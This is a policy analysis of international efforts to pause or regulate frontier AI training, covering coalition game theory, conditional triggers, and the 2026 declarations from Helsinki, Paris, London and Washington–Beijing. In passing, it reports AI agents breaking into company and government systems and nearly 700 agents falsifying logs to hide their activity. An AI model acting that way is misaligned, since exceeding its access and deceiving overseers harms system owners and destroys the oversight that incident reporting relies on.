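A coalition of three would lose by acting, so the smallest one worth joining has four members. Four is also stable, because if one state leaves, the other three do better to stop acting, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth member gets 1.5 by staying, but if it leaves, the other four still gain from acting, and it gets 4 without acting itself. The coalition therefore stops at four, with a total gain of 26 for the ten states. If all ten stayed in, they would get 6.5 each, or 65 in total.

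*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses fuller models and finds that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains. In the example, if restraint cost 8.5 instead of 3.5, the stable coalition would have nine members, but each would gain only 0.5. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) cautions that the consensus about small coalitions rests on particular worked examples. "Four out of ten" is therefore no guide to how many states would join an AI text, though the temptation to leave would still apply.

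### When two states hold nearly all the capacity

States differ greatly in how much restraint they can supply. Suppose two frontier states could each supply 4.8 units and the other eight only 0.05 each, with the same cost and benefit per unit as before. If only the eight sign, each bears a cost of 0.175 and receives a benefit of 0.4, so each is better off. The agreement then covers 80% of the states but only 4% of the possible restraint.

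Each frontier state would have to pay 16.8 and, even if all ten states took part, would get back only 10, a loss of 6.8, while each of the other eight would gain about 9.8. The total gain would still be 65, so the eight could let both frontier states break even by paying 1.7 each. But each of the eight would prefer that the other seven paid, and Barrett warns that such payments do little by themselves to sustain an agreement, because someone has to enforce them.

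This example assumes that a frontier government values safety no more than anyone else. If it valued each unit of restraint at more than 1.68 instead of 1, it would gain, even without any payment, from a pause that everyone joined. Persuading a frontier government that the danger is real could therefore achieve more than adding dozens of signatories.

### Why good compliance can mean little

A coalition of states with no frontier developers would have an excellent compliance record, because its members would have little to pause. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why such records mislead. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues reply that states may comply because the treaties require little change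 from them. They imagine a school board member who hears very few wrong notes at concerts after her district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

States also choose what they sign, so Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Both superpowers kept to the non-binding limits in SALT II, but those limits left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the most compliance problems, with Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for example, 95% heavier than announced.

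Deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In one of the paper's models, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. They can sustain a cut of 5% by threatening to answer cheating with two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37%. A promise to publish safety reports is like the small cut, while a long pause on frontier training is a much deeper commitment. A non-binding text contains no punishments, so they have to come from members' own trade or technology policies.

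A sponsor can test a draft by asking each prospective signatory what it would do differently if it signed. If 60 states without frontier developers promise to stay below 10^26 FLOP, they will almost certainly comply, and no training run will change.

### How norms spread

Counting signatures makes more sense if the aim is to change what governments regard as acceptable. Political scientists describe three stages in the spread of a norm. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. After a tipping point, other governments follow, often to conform or to look respectable. Eventually people stop debating the norm and take it for granted.

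A norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. Votes for women took some 80 years to reach 20 states, around 1930, and then spread to 48 more in the next 20 years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. A well-drafted AI text could plausibly win over 65 states, a third of today's UN membership.

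But some states are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Well over a third of the General Assembly's members supported its call to suspend executions from the first vote, but the governments that execute the most people have continued to do so. Petrova is more hopeful, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. She argues that norms can take off because of great-power opposition, as well as in spite of it.

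The landmine ban seems a shaky model for a pause. Giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer whatever the great powers do. But if a country was never going to carry out frontier training, it gains almost nothing by giving it up until the United States and China stop. The landmine approach would suit a training standard better, since national authorities can adopt common tests and incident reports one at a time.

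### What the two frontier states would need to believe

Suppose that leading alone is worth 100 to a frontier state, pausing together 60 to each, racing together 50 to each, and falling behind 0. If either state races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 1,000. The table shows one state's expected payoffs.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
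| **Pause** | 60 | 0 − 1,000*p* |
| **Race** | 100 − 1,000*p* | 50 − 1,000*p* |

If the other state pauses, pausing is the better reply when 60 is more than 100 − 1,000*p*, or when the risk of disaster exceeds 4%. If the other state races, the danger exists anyway and racing is worth 50 more than falling behind, so racing is the better reply however high the risk. Above 4%, the two states are therefore in a stag hunt, as in Carlsmith's example.

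On these numbers, a government also needs less confidence that the other will pause if it thinks disaster is more likely. At a 5% risk of disaster, it should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 83% likely to do so. At a 10% risk the threshold falls to 45%, and at 20% it falls to 24%.

All these values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them:

- If leading alone were worth 300, the threshold would rise from 4% to 24%.
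- If a disaster cost 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4%.
- If falling behind were worth −200 because it meant domination by the rival, a government that saw a 10% risk would need to be 81% confident instead of 45%.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points, a state should pause even while its rival raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a reason to think racing does add danger. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, a race also raises the risk of war between the great powers. Officials who most value the lead should therefore be among those most worried about the race, though few seem to reason this way.

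### Promises that depend on others

A conditional commitment, such as Eisenhower's 1958 offer, suits a government that would pause if others did but doesn't want to go first. Its value depends largely on the wording of the trigger, the condition that brings the promise into force.

A commitment could take effect once a set number of states, such as 60, have made it. This condition is easy to check, but the 60 might include neither frontier state.

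The commitments could take effect once "states whose companies own 80% of the world's AI computing power" have joined. American companies own most of it, so a coalition could not meet this condition without the United States, but it might without China. Members would also need to agree on an estimate of how much computing power each state's companies own.

A condition that names particular states, such as "This commitment takes effect when the United States and China have both made it", addresses the real problem directly. But it also lets either of them block the pause and gives every other signatory an excuse to do nothing in the meantime.

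One proposed treaty for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence over AI but no frontier developer, would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This trigger suits a promise to apply trade pressure, because that pressure depends on the size of the members' markets. A promise to pause needs to take effect when the states that do the training, listed by name, have joined. A single text could use both triggers and ask each state to report incidents from the day it signs. It would also need a deadline for the named states to join, such as 12 months, so that the compute threshold is not out of date when the last one does.

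A trigger can also discourage states from leaving if their departure would release everyone else. With ten equal states and a trigger of ten, a state that left would get 0 instead of the 9 it hoped for. But the other nine could get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by dissolving the agreement, so they would probably lower the trigger to nine. The threat to dissolve is credible only when the remaining members would lose by continuing, as they would in the coalition of four. Barrett notes more generally that patient states can sustain any feasible outcome by threatening to retaliate, but that this fails among three or more players who can renegotiate.

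Between two frontier states, the threat to abandon a pause is credible without any special wording, since each would want to race once the other did. It deters cheating only if the cheating is detected in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the time available for detection shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply, because their computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubled, a secret training run that would have taken 100 days could take 50. Cooperation could therefore become unsustainable even if the gap between the two countries' models stayed the same. A conditional pause between Washington and Beijing should probably also limit new data centres or provide for closer monitoring as they are built.

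### Whom to approach first

Middle powers can begin without permission from Washington or Beijing, and several groups of states issued declarations in 2026. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the main case against relying on them in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that no American government will let other countries dictate what it does on AI. He thinks a treaty that threatened the United States, such as one proposed by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, would offer each member great rewards for defecting. He also believes that campaigners have made agreement harder by announcing that they want to use foreign laws to constrain American companies. He would rather they help middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI and avoid economic decline. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises these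 countries to compete at adopting AI.

Leicht's argument is strong against a coalition that expects to force the United States to stop. It is weaker against one that writes a text and makes conditional promises, because doing so puts little burden on members and could save months if a frontier government changed its mind. Such a coalition would do well to present its text as an offer.

Both payoff examples better support starting with the frontier states. The MIRI draft does this by making the United States and China the first members of an executive council, with the expectation that their influence will lead nearly all other states to follow. In climate policy, VoxEU similarly argued for negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters.

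The best-known recent plan of this kind is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. As *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, the plan's lead author, hopes to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. These dates leave time for diplomacy but would be much too late if Amodei is right about the dangers of the coming year.

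*GPS-Bench* (2026) reports a simulation of such talks, in which AI agents played 13 participants in the dispute over American chip exports, including governments, chipmakers and AI developers. When the agents were free to choose partners, they formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members. When each agent had to include a rival, 37 of 72 attempts succeeded. The agents traded market access, older kinds of chip and computing power for safety measures, but they would not trade the most advanced technology. AI agents are a poor substitute for real governments, but the result resembles that of the Trump–Xi summit, which produced a channel for incidents but no limit on training.

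Recruiting companies first would involve the fewest participants, but companies' promises have been weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated 12 developers on whether they would halt development if their safeguards proved insufficient. The best four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Competition law also makes a joint promise risky. Companies can probably help most by telling their governments which limits they could accept.

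It makes sense to start a training standard with middle powers, which can apply the rules at home. They can also draft a pause, but its terms should, from the start, make the frontier states' participation a condition for it to take effect.

### What a coalition can offer

A pause makes outsiders safer as well as members, which gives states an incentive to free ride, but suppliers can reserve access to chips and models for members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version of this, in which an American-led allied project would buy the most advanced chips first and use them for frontier training. It could later pass them on to licensed organisations in participating states.

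Access to models became a serious concern for governments in 2026. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic at first gave only 12 partners, just over 40 other organisations and the US government access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access, ORF Middle East reports.

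In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks.

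The United States therefore largely controls the most attractive inducements. If it wanted a pause, it could recruit members quickly by offering them models and chips. As long as it opposes one, it can make the same offer to states that stay out.

Middle powers can offer some things in return, but many of these would speed up AI development. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that countries able to build a gigawatt data centre within one to two years could ask AI companies for equal access to their models. Forethought, a research group, adds that they could invest in the companies or support American foreign policy. Data centres built under such deals would add to the computing power that a later pause would have to restrain.

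Reed reports that Leicht also wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Private investment in American AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025 alone, and Brookings doubts that any group of middle powers could match such spending. If the project succeeded, a pause would need the consent of one more frontier developer.

### Pressure through markets and chips

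A jurisdiction with a large market can bar products that break its rules, but developers can meet many AI rules by changing only their paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law requires it. Leicht thinks entry conditions for a vital market can in effect govern development if a company has to change how it builds a model to meet them. A request for a risk assessment would rarely force such a change, but a ban on any new model trained above an agreed amount of compute would, because a developer could not comply by supplying more documents.

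The developer could still sell its older models in that market and the new one elsewhere. Customers in the market that imposed the ban would then fall behind, and their government would come under pressure to lift it. Barrett notes that trade sanctions often hurt those who impose them, so threats to use them are not always credible. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to those countries, which gave members an interest in carrying it out. Middle powers have few frontier developers to protect from foreign competition. They would also be threatening a larger economy, whereas in the driftnet case the larger economy made the threats.

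The chip supply chain gives a few middle powers more direct leverage. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how such countries can gain influence through "sovereign AI" strategies, including by becoming indispensable in a single part of the supply chain. Its example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies chipmaking equipment. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, discusses a coalition based on these strengths and warns that the United States might pick off its members one by one.

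If these countries stopped supplying the United States, chips already in data centres would keep running, so a cut-off would slow the growth of training runs long before it stopped any. Leicht accepts that the leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to sell chips and equipment to China if Washington denied them frontier models. Carrying out that threat would help China, the second frontier state, to catch up, which would make the race harder to slow.

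Many of the suppliers have also been moving closer to Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, began with close allies such as Britain, Australia and Israel, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign (Fortune, 2025). The European Union joined in June 2026, according to Brussels Report. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, did call in February for cooperation on AI without the United States and China, but he wanted countries to "own their own AI technologies" (ThePrint, *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration*, 2026).

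Most proposals for using this leverage seek access to frontier models. Forethought also proposes that middle powers demand a slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks Washington might refuse. A government that asked for a pause now would risk the access it most wants to secure, and would probably do so only if it feared the next generation of models more than lacking access to it.

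## The declarations and coalitions of 2026

Several middle powers began their own efforts on AI in 2026 without the United States or China. Finland and Norway published an appeal in September, France brought governments and companies together behind a declaration in November, and Britain proposed a compact for 2027 at the end of that month. The United States and China made a narrow arrangement of their own between the September appeal and the French declaration. All of these efforts deal with testing models, reporting incidents and keeping people in control of AI, and none would stop a training run or limit its size.

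### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments had already issued declarations at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both frontier states signed, but the declaration set no limits.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to a rule on training. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to set risk thresholds for their models and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so governments and companies planned to define common red lines at the next summit, in Paris. These would be levels of risk that required an international response, according to TVC News.

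The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 gave most attention to near-term problems such as jobs, consumer protection and market concentration, according to eTrade for all. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The states include China, India and seven African countries.

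The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) raises the possibility that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. If Britain's explanation was sincere, a tougher text might have won it over but would have given the Americans more to object to.

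India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The series had begun as the AI Safety Summit, but this one was called the AI Impact Summit. Macron gave a keynote on cooperation and digital sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. When AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems that summer, governments had no agreed text on what should happen next.

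### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had themselves expressed, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

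1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

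The third request comes nearest to a pause, because states that met after a model crossed a threshold could ask developers to stop. But the Call doesn't specify what states should do once they have met. It also doesn't name any thresholds, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out. States would also have to agree that a model had crossed a threshold, which METR's work at Anthropic suggests would be hard.

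The first request concerns release more than training. The term "pre-deployment" testing does not make clear whether a company must test a model before its own researchers start using it, and Amodei worries most about this internal use. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the Call does not ask anyone to slow down.

The signatories were 22 people from 20 states and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Press reports have wrongly given the number as 22 countries. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), correctly gives 20 countries.

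Eight of the 20 signatories belong to the EU, including Germany and Spain. The others include Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Türkiye and Kazakhstan. Sixteen of the 20 had signed the weaker Paris statement in 2025.

The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Brazil and Japan did not sign at the launch. Other leaders can still join, but the Finnish presidency's published list contains only the 22 original names. France is not on it, although Macron's November declaration mentioned the Call approvingly.

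### The wording that widened the first Call

Two passages probably helped bring in leaders from Africa, the Gulf and Asia. One calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The other promises scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions. A country with no testing institute of its own has to rely on the developer's claim that a model is safe, so shared evaluation would be a real gain for a country like Kenya. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution won wide support with similar promises.

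Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained on Facebook that his country wants to use AI for its own benefit, but that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. He also wanted practical ways to involve more countries. Australia soon had a more immediate reason to be concerned. Two days after the launch, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

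It also mattered that signing required little of the 20 states. None has a frontier developer, and the Call would not have obliged them to restrict one if they had. Adding a cap on training would show how much of their support depended on that. Among the Gulf states, the UAE is building very large data centres and would want to know whether a cap applied to them.

The text also leaves the form of the new institution open. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, but the Call mentions no inspectors, treaty or budget. Leaders only had to agree to "explore" the idea, so a government can sign whether it wants a strong agency or would prefer to give the work to an existing UN body. Guterres welcomed the proposal in much the same terms. The disadvantage of this openness is that the signatories have not settled anything they are likely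 to disagree about.

### Slow agreements and unused laws

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the Call addresses the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

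Spielkamp would rather the EU and the United States used the laws they already have. They could enforce European AI legislation and laws against computer hacking, and make developers liable for damage. He believes reckless behaviour would end quickly if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

This argument is strong for incidents like those of July, in which companies suffered break-ins and it is known whose agents were responsible. A court can award damages without a new treaty. Criminal cases look harder, because hacking laws generally require intent and OpenAI did not mean its agents to escape.

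This argument is weaker for training, since even perfect enforcement of existing laws would not limit the size of a run. Governments can also enforce those laws while diplomats explore a new institution, as the eight EU members that signed the Call could do with the AI Act. A few large fines would probably make developers more interested in a common international standard. But Spielkamp is right that a government can sign a declaration instead of doing something unpopular at home, which is a real risk for coalition builders.

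### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days after the Call, the White House announced two arrangements with China, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports. One is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in which officials exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. (The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) The other is a communication channel for AI incidents. According to InfoCom, the White House did not say in the announcement when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

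VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several American specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the most likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. First, he said, each government would need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to do it.

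If he is right, even this narrow deal would push both countries towards incident reporting, one of the four things a training standard could require. But the reporting would be only as good as the companies' own monitoring. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents in the July break-in tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a developer doesn't yet know what its agents have done, neither it nor its government can report it.

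Others would set a different threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

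Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had begun "that important work". He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. Neither government appears to have published any results from a November round by the beginning of December.

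Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. He still sees the talks as a useful way to build confidence. Triolo adds that the channel could stay useful even in periods of tension, provided each side can protect sensitive information.

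The bilateral arrangement matters for a coalition, despite its modest contents, because both frontier states take part. If American and Chinese officials came to understand each other's tests, a later agreement on capability thresholds could at least refer to those tests. But exchanging good practice doesn't oblige either government to run a test, and no announced part of the arrangement deals with the size or timing of training runs.

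### The Paris Call

Companies as well as governments signed Macron's "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security" of 9 November. About 50 people, including Altman, Amodei and Bessent, joined the meeting by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The declaration contains three groups of commitments. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers will disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Everyone will improve the reporting of serious incidents, with confidential channels for whistleblowers.

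One sentence in the Government of the Netherlands' version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) deals with training. In it, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models' operations, "including during training and internal use", with pauses among the examples. No other multilateral text of 2026 mentions pausing a training run.

Under the Paris wording, companies promise to be able to stop, but no rule says when they must. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further by naming a condition under which a company would not develop a model, though the Paris wording is better on internal use. The promise also makes sense as preparation, since a government that later wanted a pause would find it easier to get one from companies that had already practised interrupting a run. The mechanisms cover only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of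 an open model that other people have downloaded.

The signatories also commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, but only with standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The EU has such standards. Where a national government has set none, the commitment requires very little, and the US government rejects most of the standards that the other signatories would want to include.

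It is not entirely clear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), together with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. Its nine governments are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the news site Arab48. Three more leaders may have signed overnight, since the declaration was open to new signatures, or the Dutch list may include governments that took part without signing.

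The texts also differ slightly. The French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one call for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. The difference is small and in a preamble, but coalition members who promise slightly different things will have trouble judging whether they have kept their promises.

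The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The text concerns common standards, but the EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Arab48. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five American developers for the end of 2025, and the two that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had a little under half of the total.

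The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. BetaKit asks how anyone will enforce the commitments, and how much they can achieve without the two countries that lead the AI race. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, which suggests that the common framework may turn out rather loose.

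A narrower text won much more support from governments that week. Dozens of countries, including Egypt, South Africa, Germany and the UAE, signed a Children First Declaration in France, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children*. Macron said they had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing and authorisation. This is a rule about release, and it is stricter than anything in the Paris Call. It was presumably easier to accept because nobody wants to argue against protecting children, and because the signatories gave themselves until 2045 to achieve concrete results.

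### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain announced a plan for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

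Burnham relied on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

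This is a more direct argument for slowing down than any in the Call for Control or the Paris Call, yet Burnham did not ask for a slower pace. The first guardrail could still slow development, because if people must be able to step in when AI builds its own successor, a standard could require a developer to stop the work until somebody has checked it. Burnham said he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Whether the compact will affect training depends on the technical standards, which the institute is to publish for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

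Leaders are due to adopt the compact on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs will be about five times bigger by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act but has not proposed an interim agreement.

The G20's main advantage is that it includes both frontier states, but it works by consensus, so either can keep anything it dislikes out of the compact. Of the 19 member states, five signed the Call for Control and three more (Britain, France and Japan) are on the longer list for the Paris Call. The other 11 include both frontier states, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Russia.

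Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The US government also has less expertise to contribute than one might expect. Its counterpart to the British institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. Burnham has offered the British institute's help to other countries, which may be the most attractive part of his plan for governments that can't test models themselves.

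Britain now has to write a text that is substantial enough to meet its own 2025 objection and acceptable to an American government that disliked even the weak Paris statement.

### China's own organisation

China made its main institutional proposal earlier than any of these. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible seat. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and to align national rules and technical standards, and did not present it as a way to limit training.

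China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and its foreign ministry repeated this in September when it called the talks with Washington an "important pathway". A separate organisation based in China is slightly at odds with that aim. But a UN member that found the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue too slow might welcome an institution that immediately offered models and training for engineers. A coalition for a pause would then be asking that country to show restraint while a frontier state offered it technology.

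### Who signed what

| Text | Signed by | Notable absences | Asked of states | Asked of companies | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | US, China, Britain, France, India, Japan | Common standards, shared incident reports, exploring a new institution | Safety protocols, tests before deployment, independent evaluation | No direct request, but states could meet when models cross capability thresholds |
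| US–China arrangement, 25 September | US and China | All others | Warnings of serious incidents, exchange of views | Nothing directly | Not covered |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six or nine states, nine or ten companies | US, China, India, Germany, Google, Meta | Common evaluation framework, incident alerts, protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure of risks, independent evaluation, means of shutdown | Developers must be able to interrupt it |
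| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Nobody yet | – | Agreement on four guardrails | Openness about risks, incident reports, outside checks | Undecided |

### What each bloc wants

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about AI itself. They want computing power, skills and a share of the benefits, and they tend to support safety texts that include these. But only five of the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 signed the Call for Control, and three of those (Singapore, the UAE and Bahrain) are rich. To win their support, a pause would have to offer them much more, since a poor country could reasonably suspect that a pause would freeze the present distribution of power.

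China shares the demand for access, and it benefits when other countries see American controls on chips and models as the obstacle to it. China can also count on many votes in a UN forum. A coalition of mostly Western states that wrote rules first and invited China afterwards would meet the same suspicion as Amodei's plan.

European governments mostly want common standards. These would add little burden for them because they already have the AI Act, and would weaken the complaint that Europe regulates alone. These governments have also become nervous about depending on the United States. SecurityWeek reports that the White House's dispute with Anthropic had fuelled European distrust of American dominance before the G7's working lunch on AI at Evian in June, as the US government had just forced the company to take its newest models offline. Some European leaders therefore want a say over frontier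 AI partly to keep their access to it.

The American government wants freedom of action on AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the American government joins arrangements that don't restrict its developers, such as the incident channel, and it leads one coalition. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica to protect the technology and infrastructure that advanced AI needs (UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*).

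Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both that declaration and the Call for Control. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, which would bring the overlap to six of the Call's 21 parties. The two texts are compatible, because a government can want both secure chip supplies and tested models. But the declaration promises benefits that governments can use soon, and if the United States ever made membership depend on staying out of a pause, several of the Call's signatories would face a difficult choice.

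### Do the texts build on one another?

These efforts mostly overlap in content. The Paris Call cites the Call for Control, the Seoul commitments and the September meeting of the Security Council as groundwork, and Burnham's guardrails repeat many of the requests to companies in both declarations. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published a joint statement on AI that covers international governance (UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), so the sponsors are evidently talking to one another. All these efforts, including the one between Washington and Beijing, include reporting of serious incidents.

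Membership has not grown in the same way. Five of the six governments on the Canadian list for the Paris Call had already signed the Call for Control, so Macron added companies but only one new state, France. Of the 20 states that signed the Call for Control, 15 are missing from both versions of the Paris list, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Even if all nine governments on the Dutch list signed, the two declarations together have 24 states. That is an eighth of the UN's membership, well short of the about a third at which norms have tended to start spreading.

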